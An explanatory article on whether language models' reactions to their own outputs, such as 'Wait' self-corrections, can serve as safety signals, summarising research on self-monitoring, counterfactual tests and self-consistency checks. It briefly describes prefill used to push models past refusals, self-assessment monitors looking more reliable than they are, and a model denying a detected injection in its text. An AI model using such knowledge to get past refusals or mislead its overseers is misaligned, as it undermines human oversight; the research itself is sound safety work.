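# Introspective reactivity in language models: whether a system's reactions to its own outputs can be used as a safety signal

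## How a language model comes to read its own output

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. It adds each piece to the conversation so far and uses the longer text to produce the next piece. Its output therefore becomes part of its input, and the model sometimes reacts to it by correcting a figure, expressing doubt, apologising, or denying that it wrote a passage. Introspective reactivity is a name for changes in a model's behaviour, reports or internal state caused by its own earlier output.

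Suppose a user asks for 17 times 24. The model answers 398, then writes, "Wait, 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, so it is 408." The second answer is right, and nobody had pointed out the mistake. Perhaps something inside the model registered the error, or perhaps the model often writes "Wait" after sums, whether they are right or wrong, and this one happened to be wrong.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) found the word "wait" in both correct and incorrect reasoning. Sometimes the model went on to rethink, and sometimes it only double-checked an answer it had already reached. A model can also react to a mistake without fixing it. Futurism reported that when users asked ChatGPT about a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, one reply offered a wrong symbol, continued with "No—hold on", and cycled through dozens more.

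The question has become practical because companies now let AI agents check their own work before a person sees it. GitHub's coding agent reviews its own changes before it opens a pull request (a proposal to change shared code), and GitHub (2026) has since extended its automatic reviewer to pull requests that bots write.

### Tokens, activations and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, given the $t$ tokens already there. The software that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and the model repeats the process on the longer sequence.

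In most settings, the model's next token is drawn at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If it gives 408 a probability of 0.9 and 398 a probability of 0.05 (treating each number as one token), it will write 398 about once in twenty tries. It cannot then erase 398, which becomes part of the input to every later step. The model can correct it only by writing more text.

To turn a sequence into a set of probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. At every layer, each token has its own long list of numbers, called activations. Activations depend on the text being processed, while the model's weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

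Attention is the operation by which one position in the text draws on earlier positions. From each token's activations the layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) offers an intuitive gloss: the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value for the content it passes on. The layer compares the current token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every token up to and including the current one, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

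$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Since later tokens will need the same keys and values again, the software keeps them in memory, in a store that engineers call the key-value cache. So when the model comes to write "Wait", the keys and values from the steps around 398 are still available, and attention can draw on them.

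This information moves upward through the layers at one position, and forward from earlier positions to later ones at the same layer, but never downward. What the top layers compute at one position can therefore reach the bottom layers at the next position only through the token that the software drew. That token shows that the model wrote 398, but not that 408 had the higher probability. The cache holds much more information than the token and may preserve some trace of 408's higher probability.

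### Through the text or through the stored state

A reaction can therefore come from the visible text. The model processes "17 times 24 is 398" much as it would if someone else had written it. It gets a different answer this time, so a correction becomes the likely continuation. Any competent reader of the same text could make that correction.

Text in a model's context can strongly affect what the model writes next, whether the model or someone else wrote it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether models repair errors in their own output. When the experimenters appended the word "Wait" to the output of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, the model's average accuracy rose from 0.045 to 0.793. The model evidently already had the ability to correct its errors, and adding one word was enough to elicit it.

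The other way is through the stored activations. While producing 398, the model may have computed a strong preference for 408, and a later step may detect what remains of that preference in the cache. An unlucky draw and a real miscalculation leave exactly the same text, but the model's earlier state conflicts with that text if the draw was unlucky. It may agree with the text entirely if the model miscalculated, leaving no conflict for a later step to detect.

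*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same two possibilities. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted a random word into the responses of the company's Claude models and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They typically answered that it was an accident. A model might reach this answer by recomputing from the input what it would have said, without using its earlier state, or by using the "intention" it had stored before the word appeared. Lindsey allows for a spectrum between the two, and uses the term introspection only when the internal state's influence does not pass through the model's sampled output.

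*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) presents a formal result that using the cached keys and values gives exactly the same output as processing the full text again. In ordinary use, then, the text and the weights fully determine what the cache holds. Any advantage the model has is over readers who have the text but not the weights, and most overseers are in that position.

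Experiments on this question therefore look artificial, because researchers have to make the stored state and the text disagree to separate their effects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They fixed the wording of a first exchange, altered the model's activations while it processed that exchange, then removed the alteration and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words were the same with and without the alteration, so the model could detect it only through the cache. When they asked the question alone, the alteration raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the alteration raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. This shows that stored state can shape a later report, at least when the disturbance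 is strong and the prompt helps, but not that models use stored state in responding to their everyday mistakes.

The word "Wait" has causes inside the model, like any other token. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of patterns in the activations just before the word that raise or lower its probability. Some of these patterns accompany double-checking or expressions of uncertainty, and others accompany restarting the problem or recalling a known fact, so the word does not correspond to any single internal event.

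### Turns, reasoning and prefill

A language model receives a chat as one continuous sequence, with special markers separating the turns. The user turn contains what the person wrote, and the assistant turn contains the model's reply. As G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*, post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, typically trains the model only on the assistant's side. A model may therefore treat the same sentence differently depending on which turn it appears in.

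Before answering, many current models also write reasoning text that users often do not see. This text becomes part of the sequence like any other, and the model uses it when writing the answer. The model's reactions to its own output may or may not appear there. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. Models of the R1 family reached the correct final answer without openly correcting the planted error in 55% to 78% of cases, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, openly backtracked in 42.7%. Counting corrections in the R1 models' reasoning would therefore have missed most of their recoveries.

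Since turns are only labelled stretches of text, someone else can write in the model's turn. Text of that kind is a prefill. Attackers use it to push a model past a refusal, and researchers use it to test how a model continues from a position it did not choose. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, illustrate the possibilities with a harmless question: indie games or blockbuster games? Claude Opus 4.5, left alone, picks indie games. An experimenter can insert half-finished reasoning that leans towards blockbusters, or write the first 25 or so words of an answer in their favour. A third option is to invent an entire earlier reply, after which the user asks for one final choice. In the sample transcripts Claude drifts back to indie games each time, once with "Actually though, wait". (Engineers also use "prefill" in an unrelated sense, found for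 example in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), for the processing of a prompt before the first new token.)

Text is on-policy if the model under test generated it, and off-policy if it came from a person or another model. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The difference can be measured without asking the model anything. G. and Lindsey had five chat models process answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some from the other models, and measured the entropy of their predictions, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one next token. All five had the lowest entropy on their own text. In a wider comparison across model sizes, the entropy gap between a model's own text and other text was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters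 and largest at about 70 billion. The gap was nearly absent in the versions of Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3 32B from before post-training.

A test with planted, off-policy errors may therefore measure a different reaction from the one a model has to its own errors. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Attribution Bias* that developers often evaluate monitors on fixed examples, where a model can look more reliable than it is when judging its own actions in deployment.

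### Scoring a reaction as an alarm

To use a model's reactions as warnings, an overseer needs a set of outputs whose quality is known from another source. The detection rate is the share of defective outputs the model reacts to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs it reacts to as if they were defective. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that wrote "Wait" after every sentence would have a perfect detection rate but would also react to every sound output.

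Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, scored "wait" in this way. For each mathematics problem they prepared a run of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error, let the model continue from both, and checked whether the word appeared within two sentences. In a version of the open model OLMo-3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for mathematics, it followed 73.7% of the faulty beginnings and 25.4% of the clean ones. With those rates rounded to 75% and 25%, and supposing that 20 outputs in 100 are defective, the count comes out like this:

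| | Model writes "Wait" | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 35 reactions, 15 (43%) point to a real defect. Another 5 defective outputs are among the 65 that drew no reaction. The 43% depends heavily on how common defects are. If only 4 outputs in 100 were defective, a system with the same detection and false-alarm rates would react to 27 outputs, of which 3 would be defective.

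Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to separate how well an alarm discriminates from how readily it goes off. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), explains that the theory is also used to measure how well people's confidence tracks their correctness. Kou and colleagues use its standard index of sensitivity, $d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Before reinforcement learning, the detection rate was 47.1% and the false-alarm rate was 19.9%, which gives a $d'$ of 0.77; afterwards it was 1.29. The training made "wait" a better indicator of error but also a more frequent false alarm, so its weight as evidence has to be measured again for each version of a model. The errors were planted arithmetic slips, and the rates may not hold for mistakes the model makes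 itself.

The absence of "Wait" must be interpreted with the same care. Kou and colleagues traced the word mostly to training data. They looked at 18 cases where developers applied reinforcement learning to a model that lacked the word. It stayed almost absent in 17 of them, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. A model can therefore get much better at mathematics without picking up the habit of saying when it checks a step.

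Some reactions come in degrees, such as a risk rating from 0 to 10. The overseer must then choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more defects but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random defective output is rated worse than a random sound one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no alarm, the AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound outputs that raise no alarm, which in the table is (0.75 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.75.

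That one number can describe very different alarms. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had tampered with its earlier text, it detected between 9% and 35% of the prefills that went against its preferences, depending on the prefill's position, and raised no false alarms. Even the best of these results gives only (0.35 + 1) / 2 = 0.675, lower than the figure for "Wait" in the table. But suppose an alarm with that 35% detection rate and no false alarms were used to find defects that occur in 4 of every 100 outputs. In 100 outputs, it would go off once or twice, correctly each time, and miss two or three defects. The "Wait" alarm would miss only one, but someone would have to check 24 sound outputs.

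## What introspective reactivity means

"Introspective reactivity" has no settled meaning, and the terms researchers use for a model's responses to its own text overlap a good deal. One such term is metacognition, which in psychology means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Liu and colleagues report that the literature on language models has no clear definition of the term, and that researchers often apply it to any case in which a model reflects on an answer and revises it. Using such reactions as a safety signal requires a more precise definition of what counts as one.

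The definition has three parts. The model must have produced some earlier output, which can be a single word, a reasoning step, a whole answer, or an action such as running a command. What the model writes, does or computes must then change. And the earlier output must have caused that change. Causation is the hardest part to establish, because later text follows earlier text whether or not it depends on it.

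The word "introspective" fits only loosely, because the term as used here includes reactions that come only from rereading the text, which fall outside Lindsey's narrower use of "introspection". Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, also don't count a model's description of how it did its "creative" writing as introspection. They do accept, as a minimal case, a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. On either view, a model that rereads its poem and changes a line has reacted to its output.

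### The counterfactual test

Take the model that answered 398 when a user asked for 17 times 24, and then wrote "Wait". To find out whether 398 caused the "Wait", an experimenter keeps the question, the instructions and the settings as they were, replaces 398 with 408, and lets the model continue. If "Wait" still appears, the wrong number did not cause it. Because the software draws tokens at random, a single run proves little, so the experimenter repeats both versions many times and compares the rates:

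$$\Delta = P(R \mid c, y) - P(R \mid c, y')$$

Here $R$ is the reaction, $c$ is everything before the output, $y$ is the output and $y'$ is its replacement. If $\Delta$ is zero, the replacement made no difference to how often the model reacted. Kou and colleagues ran a test of this form with their planted arithmetic slips, and after reinforcement learning $\Delta$ for "Wait" was 48.3 percentage points.

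The choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Replacing the wrong answer, 398, with the correct one, 408, tests whether the model reacts to the error, while rewording the wrong answer tests whether it reacts to the phrasing. Deleting the answer is a poor test because almost any remark about it would disappear, including remarks unrelated to its quality.

Holding the rest fixed matters because a confidence score can change a lot while the output stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models' answers to four sets of questions and kept every answer unchanged. They compared the confidence that the models stated in words with the probability that the models gave to the answer's tokens, and then changed the context in which they read that probability. They used expected calibration error, which is roughly the average distance between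 a confidence score and the actual share of correct answers. Changing the context shifted the gap between the two kinds of confidence by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap itself, which was 0.304. An experimenter who changes the prompt along with the output therefore cannot tell which of them changed the score.

The test has two weaknesses. First, a replacement written by the experimenter is a prefill, and the model may respond differently to off-policy text. One remedy is to sample several answers from the model and use a correct one as the replacement. The second weakness is harder to fix. Replacing the text also replaces the activations the model computes from it, so the test cannot show whether a reaction came through the visible words or the stored state.

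### Sorting reactions

Some reactions are spontaneous, like the "Wait" after 398, while others are answers to a question. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, effort and ability. Effort and ability were most often the best predictors of failure, and confidence usually was not. Using the best single scale instead of confidence raised the AUROC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones on the standard tasks, and by 6.7 and 8.9 respectively on the hard tasks.

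It is less clear that these ratings were reactions to the answers. A model could rate its effort as high because the question was hard, and give the same rating whatever it had answered. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found effort and ability ratings useful when the models gave them before attempting the task, with no answer to react to. To show that the answers mattered, researchers would have to swap a right answer for a wrong one and ask for the ratings again.

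Reactions can also appear in different places. A model can state its reaction in words, such as "that figure looks wrong". It can react through its behaviour, as when an agent types the wrong file name and uses the right one in its next command without mentioning the error. Or the reaction may appear only in the model's activations, where an overseer needs special tools to find it. The nearest published example of this last kind comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that a model's activations showed it had detected an injected concept even when the model denied this in its sampled text. However, that model was reacting to the injection rather than to anything it had written.

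Finally, reactions differ in what they are about. The correction from 398 to 408 concerns correctness. A model that begins to explain how to break into a neighbour's house, then stops and declines to continue, reacts to harm. The Claude models that called an inserted word an accident were reacting to a question of authorship. Here are some simple cases placed on all three axes:

| Reaction | Spontaneous or prompted | Where it shows | What it concerns |
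|---|---|---|---|
| After writing 398, the model adds "Wait" and gives 408 | Spontaneous | Words | Correctness |
| An agent makes a private file public, then restricts it again without comment | Spontaneous | Behaviour | Harm |
| Asked how risky its last command was, an agent answers 8 out of 10 | Prompted | Words | Harm |
| Asked whether it meant to write a word that someone else inserted, the model denies it | Prompted | Words | Authorship |
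| Activations differ after a wrong sum and a right one, but the text continues in the same way | Spontaneous | Activations only | Correctness |

The categories can overlap. The reaction "I didn't mean to delete that folder" concerns both harm and authorship, and an overseer would want to know which of the two caused it.

### Reactivity in psychology

Psychologists already use "reactivity" for something else. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, use the word when people change their behaviour or performance in response to being measured or observed. They call reactivity positive when measuring improves performance and negative when it makes performance worse. Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024), in *Reactivity in the human sciences*, describe two standard views. On one, reactivity occurs when people's awareness of being studied affects them. On the other,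 it covers any effect of the research that the researcher did not intend.

In both versions the cause is part of the research, while in introspective reactivity it is something the model itself produced. To test for the first kind, a psychologist compares people who were asked the question with people who were not. The counterfactual test for introspective reactivity keeps the question and changes the model's earlier output.

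The older term reflects an old worry about introspection. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts the objection that introspecting would interfere with the state the person was trying to observe. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024) provides a clear modern demonstration. Students saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds, one with 45 dots and the other with 55, and judged which had more. In some blocks they chose between "left" and "right". In others they gave their confidence at the same time, by choosing between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". Accuracy was 78% without the confidence judgement and 75% with it. In a second experiment it fell from 79.2% to 71.3%. When students chose a side first and rated their confidence afterwards, accuracy was 79.8%, about the same as with no rating.

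The effect does not always go in that direction. On Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns, Double and Birney found that confidence ratings helped older adults who were sure of their reasoning ability and hurt those who were not. In their later paper, *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), a rating that had nothing to do with the task but contained the word "confident" produced the same effect, and leaving that word out of the ordinary confidence rating removed it. The participants may have been responding more to a reminder of how they saw their own ability than to an examination of their answers.

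Language models show little sign of the same effect on accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compares models' accuracy on three text-labelling tasks with and without an added line asking for confidence. Across 48 comparisons, the median change was a gain of 0.2 percentage points. Ignoring direction, the median change was 1.7 points and the largest was 11.4, so individual results sometimes moved, but not consistently up or down. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports no effect on accuracy across eight tasks, but it found that asking for confidence could modestly shift the probabilities inside base models, which have not had chat training.

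A model's internal state is easier to disturb. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They tracked wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity using probes, simple measurements fitted to read one property from a model's activations. After each reply they asked the model to rate one of these from 0 to 9, then removed the question and the rating before the conversation continued. This let them compare the activations at the start of the rating with those at the start of the model's next ordinary reply.

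The rating question shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Readings from consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but after a rating question the correlation with the next ordinary reply fell to 0.12. The ratings matched the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. Among the cases with a clear positive association, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings when Martorell and Bianchi read it after the question, and 2.0% when they read it before.

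A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings just as much, so the effect does not depend on asking about feelings. Any abrupt request for a number may cause it. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that a probe at the start of the answer may partly detect the rating the model is about to give. Either explanation makes it harder to treat the rating as a description of the model's state during its previous reply.

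Marchionni and colleagues distinguish benign reactivity, which leaves the quantity under study unchanged, from malignant reactivity, which alters it in an uncontrolled way. Asking a model for its confidence looks mostly benign when the researcher is measuring accuracy, but asking it to rate its state can be malignant when the researcher wants to measure that state.

An overseer also has to consider when to ask a model how confident it is. Asking before the model answers can affect the answer itself, and asking afterwards can still affect how the model judges what it wrote. A prompted reaction therefore has at least two possible causes, the output and the question, and a test for one has to hold the other fixed.

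### Monitoring and control

A model may detect a problem with its output without acting on it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out the standard way to describe this separation in people. It divides thinking into an object level, where a person does the task, and a meta level, which represents how the task is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, while control carries it back and can start, continue or stop an action. Control alone brings back no information about the task, so a system needs monitoring as a logically separate component. The paper also describes a "spylike" mechanism that has information about the system but no power over it.

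A language model has no obvious division into levels, since the same network writes the text and processes it again. Even so, its reactions can show either function without the other. Suppose a model, when asked, rates its answer's chance of being right at 2 out of 10 but leaves the answer as it is. If low ratings go with wrong answers, this is monitoring without control. A model that rewrites its answer every time a user asks it to check is exercising control, but perhaps with no information about whether the answer needed changing. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports something close to this. When prompted to rethink, models changed their minds about 83% of initially correct answers, almost as often as they did about wrong ones.

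Self-monitoring can be useful for safety even if the model does not control its own outputs. The model can judge its outputs and leave a person or other software to decide whether to accept, revise or block them. A spylike monitor, which only reports what it observes, would be enough, provided its information is accurate and reaches the overseer.

Control can also come before monitoring. In *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006) begin from William James's suggestion that people feel afraid because they run away. In the usual account of learning, students judge some material to be hard and then spend more time on it. Koriat and colleagues argue that students may also judge material to be hard because they have spent a lot of time on it. The two directions predict opposite results. Extra effort should make people feel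 more competent when they put it in to reach a goal, but less competent when difficult material requires it. They found evidence for both, even within a single situation.

Suppose a language model makes three false starts on a problem and then reports low confidence. It may have had an internal indication of trouble all along, or it may simply be continuing a text that contains three false starts in a natural way. The report counts as a reaction to the earlier output if the model would have reported higher confidence without the false starts. But an overseer who could see the false starts might have reached the same judgement without the report.

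### Hard cases

A chatbot might begin its second reply with "I apologise for the confusion" in every conversation, even when an experimenter replaces its first reply with a faultless one. The apology does not depend on what the first reply contains, so it is a habit and not a reaction in the sense defined here. Deleting the first reply would give a misleading result, because the apology would disappear only because there was no longer a second reply.

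A model may pick up "Wait" from its training data, but errors still affect when it uses the word, so this is not the same kind of habit. In the data from Kou and colleagues, "Wait" was about a third as common after clean beginnings as after faulty ones. This suggests that about a third of the "Waits" after an error would have appeared without it, assuming that an error never prevents a "Wait" that would otherwise have come. The remaining two thirds are reactions to the error, but they can't be identified from the word itself.

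A user's displeasure is harder to separate from the model's own assessment. Suppose the model answers 398, the user replies with a frowning emoji, and the model changes its answer to 408. It may have reacted to the number, to the frown, or to both. Tone can affect what models report about themselves. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks all raised the confidence that models stated, with approval having the largest effect. To test whether the number mattered, the experimenter keeps the frown and replaces 398 with 408. If the model abandons 408 just as readily, it is responding to the user, but if it abandons only 398, it is also responding to its earlier output, which the frown prompted it to recheck.

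A test that compares only final answers can miss a model's silent reaction to an error. In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, models of the R1 family often reached the correct final answer without openly correcting the mistake. Their final answer may then be the same with or without the error, in which case $\Delta$ is zero for the final answer. This could happen because the model used the faulty step and its later processing compensated, or because it ignored the faulty step and worked from the original question. Only the first is a reaction to the error. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to compare the intermediate steps or the activations, and even a difference there may be hard to interpret.

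In the last case, a second copy of the model reads the text. If the copy receives the whole conversation with the same turn markers and settings, it computes what the original would have computed, so it isn't useful to say that the output belongs to one and not the other. If someone instead pastes the answer into a new conversation as a user's message, the copy is reviewing outside material. Its criticism can be good, but it is fresh-context review, not introspective reactivity, even though the weights are the same.

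Accounts of introspection are stricter about whether a copy could do equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) requires, at a minimum, that introspection yield knowledge only of one's own mind, so a method that works equally well on other minds does not qualify. *Looking Inward* (2024) applies a similar test: a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, would not report that fact. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests whether a model's answers about its own probabilities are better than another model with nearly identical knowledge would allow. A reaction that fails these tests still counts as a reaction and may still be useful to an overseer. For example, if a copy in a new conversation finds the same errors equally often,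 the original may have needed only the text to react as it did.

### When a reaction is a signal

A reaction becomes a signal of defects when it is more frequent after defective outputs than after sound ones:

$$P(R \mid \text{defective}) > P(R \mid \text{sound})$$

How much the overseer can then learn from a single reaction also depends on how common defects are. This condition resembles the counterfactual test, which compares two outputs that follow the same question, but it compares outputs from actual use, where defective and sound outputs usually follow different questions.

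A model's output can cause a reaction that is useless as a warning of error. Suppose a model adds "please double-check this" after long answers but not short ones. Shortening an answer removes the remark, so the answer's length causes it. But if long answers are no more likely to be wrong than short ones, the remark doesn't help predict errors.

A model's reactions can also signal errors that the model itself has not detected. Suppose a model backs down whenever a user frowns, whatever it has said, and users frown more often at wrong answers. The model will back down more often after wrong answers, but the information comes entirely from the users, so the signal will fail on questions where they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Similarly, a model that expresses doubt after every hard question will express it more often after wrong answers, because hard questions produce more of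 them. An overseer could get the same warning by checking how hard the question was before the model answered, and the warning would not help them tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same hard question.

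## How it differs from a self-consistency check

In a self-consistency check, an overseer asks a model the same question several times and sees whether the answers agree. The model produces each answer without the others in its context, and separate software compares them, so the model does not examine its own outputs. If a model's doubts only track how hard the questions are, an overseer can measure that difficulty more directly with this check.

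### Voting over repeated answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, as a way to make models more accurate on problems that take several steps of reasoning. The procedure is short:

1. Give the model the question, with a prompt that leads it to write out its reasoning before the answer.
2. Draw $k$ complete responses, all from the same starting point, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
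3. Discard the reasoning and group the responses by their final answer.
4. Return the answer with the largest group.
5. Treat that group's share of the responses as the confidence.

If $a_i$ is the final answer in response $i$, the last two steps are

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

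One of Wang and colleagues' examples asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B always took the most probable next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two randomly sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different reasoning. The method relies on correct solutions tending to agree with each other more than incorrect ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common answer from 40 responses raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of responses giving the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty.

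"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports 74.1% accuracy when each vote was weighted by the probability the model had given to that response, adjusted for length. This was no better than a plain count, because the model gave nearly equal probabilities to all its solutions. For that model, agreement between solutions carried information that the probability of a single solution did not.

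### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting works well when the answers are numbers or options on a list. Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed this with semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

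Here $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 if the first two are grouped together.

Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model to judge this. They checked 300 of the answers by hand and found that the model's judgements were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

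Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore also used a version that only counts, where $p(c)$ is the share of the samples in group $c$. Suppose ten runs on 17 times 24 give 408 seven times, 398 twice and 418 once. Then

$$H = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

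in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If all ten runs give 398, then $H = -1 \ln 1 = 0$, exactly as if all ten had given 408, and the check is silent about the error.

A score of zero doesn't prove that the model would never answer correctly. If the model had a 10% chance of writing 408 on each run, none of ten runs would produce it about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

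The grouping can also go wrong. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Farquhar and colleagues' software counted these as two meanings and treated the model as uncertain, although the difference probably did not matter to the question.

Longer texts need an extra step because two accurate biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and had the original model answer those questions from scratch. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, also detects errors by sampling several responses and checking whether they are consistent. A related method, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a simple version based on word counts. It pools the sampled responses with the one being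 tested and estimates how often each word in the tested response, or a close synonym, appears in the pool. A name or date that appears in only one response gets a low probability. In these methods, too, the model writes the additional samples without reading the response being tested.

### The spread of answers and the response to one answer

A self-consistency check estimates $P(y \mid c)$, the probability that a model gives each answer $y$ in context $c$. Introspective reactivity concerns $P(R \mid c, y)$, the probability of a reaction $R$ after the model has given answer $y$ in that context.

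Semantic entropy is therefore a property of the question and cannot identify which answer is wrong. In the 7–2–1 example, the score is 0.80 whether the user received 408 or 398. An overseer can instead score an answer by the share of runs that gave it, here 0.7 for 408 and 0.2 for 398, but that score still depends only on how often the answer comes up. A reaction can depend on what the answer says, so a model may recheck 398 and find it wrong even if it wrote 398 on every run.

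The two signals can therefore come apart in both directions:

| Samples | Reaction | Example | What an overseer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | None | All ten runs give 398 without comment | The answer may be right or a stable error. Ten uncommented runs of 408 would look the same. |
| Agree | Doubt | All ten runs give 398, and each adds "Wait" | There may be a stable error that further work exposes, or the model may say "Wait" after every sum. |
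| Disagree | None | A model names different targets for the same drug, each time without a caveat | The answer is unreliable, and the confident wording is no reassurance. |
| Disagree | Doubt | The runs split 7–2–1, and the model questions 398 but not 408 | The question is difficult for the model, and the doubt suggests which answer to reject. |

The drug in the third row is sotorasib, which targets KRAS G12C. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes outputs this correct target and sometimes outputs KRAS G12D. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, and designed semantic entropy to detect them.

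A model's reaction to its own output is most useful to an overseer when the samples agree, because a self-consistency check misses errors that the samples share. When the samples disagree, the model's doubt may add very little, since a hard question can cause both the disagreement and the doubt. Counting them as two independent warnings would overstate the evidence.

A reaction might be an indirect measure of the spread among a model's sampled answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point to a theory that people's confidence comes from the consistency of the candidate answers they generate internally. If a model's stated doubt worked like this, it would take less compute than a self-consistency check but miss the same errors. This could be tested by checking whether the model expresses doubt about errors it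 repeats across samples.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats with the same meaning every time it is sampled. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 agreed with the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

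The exact count depends on the sampling. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most probable tokens, and a higher setting would probably reduce the agreement. The trend still makes self-consistency checks less useful, because the errors they find best are the ones that disappear as models improve.

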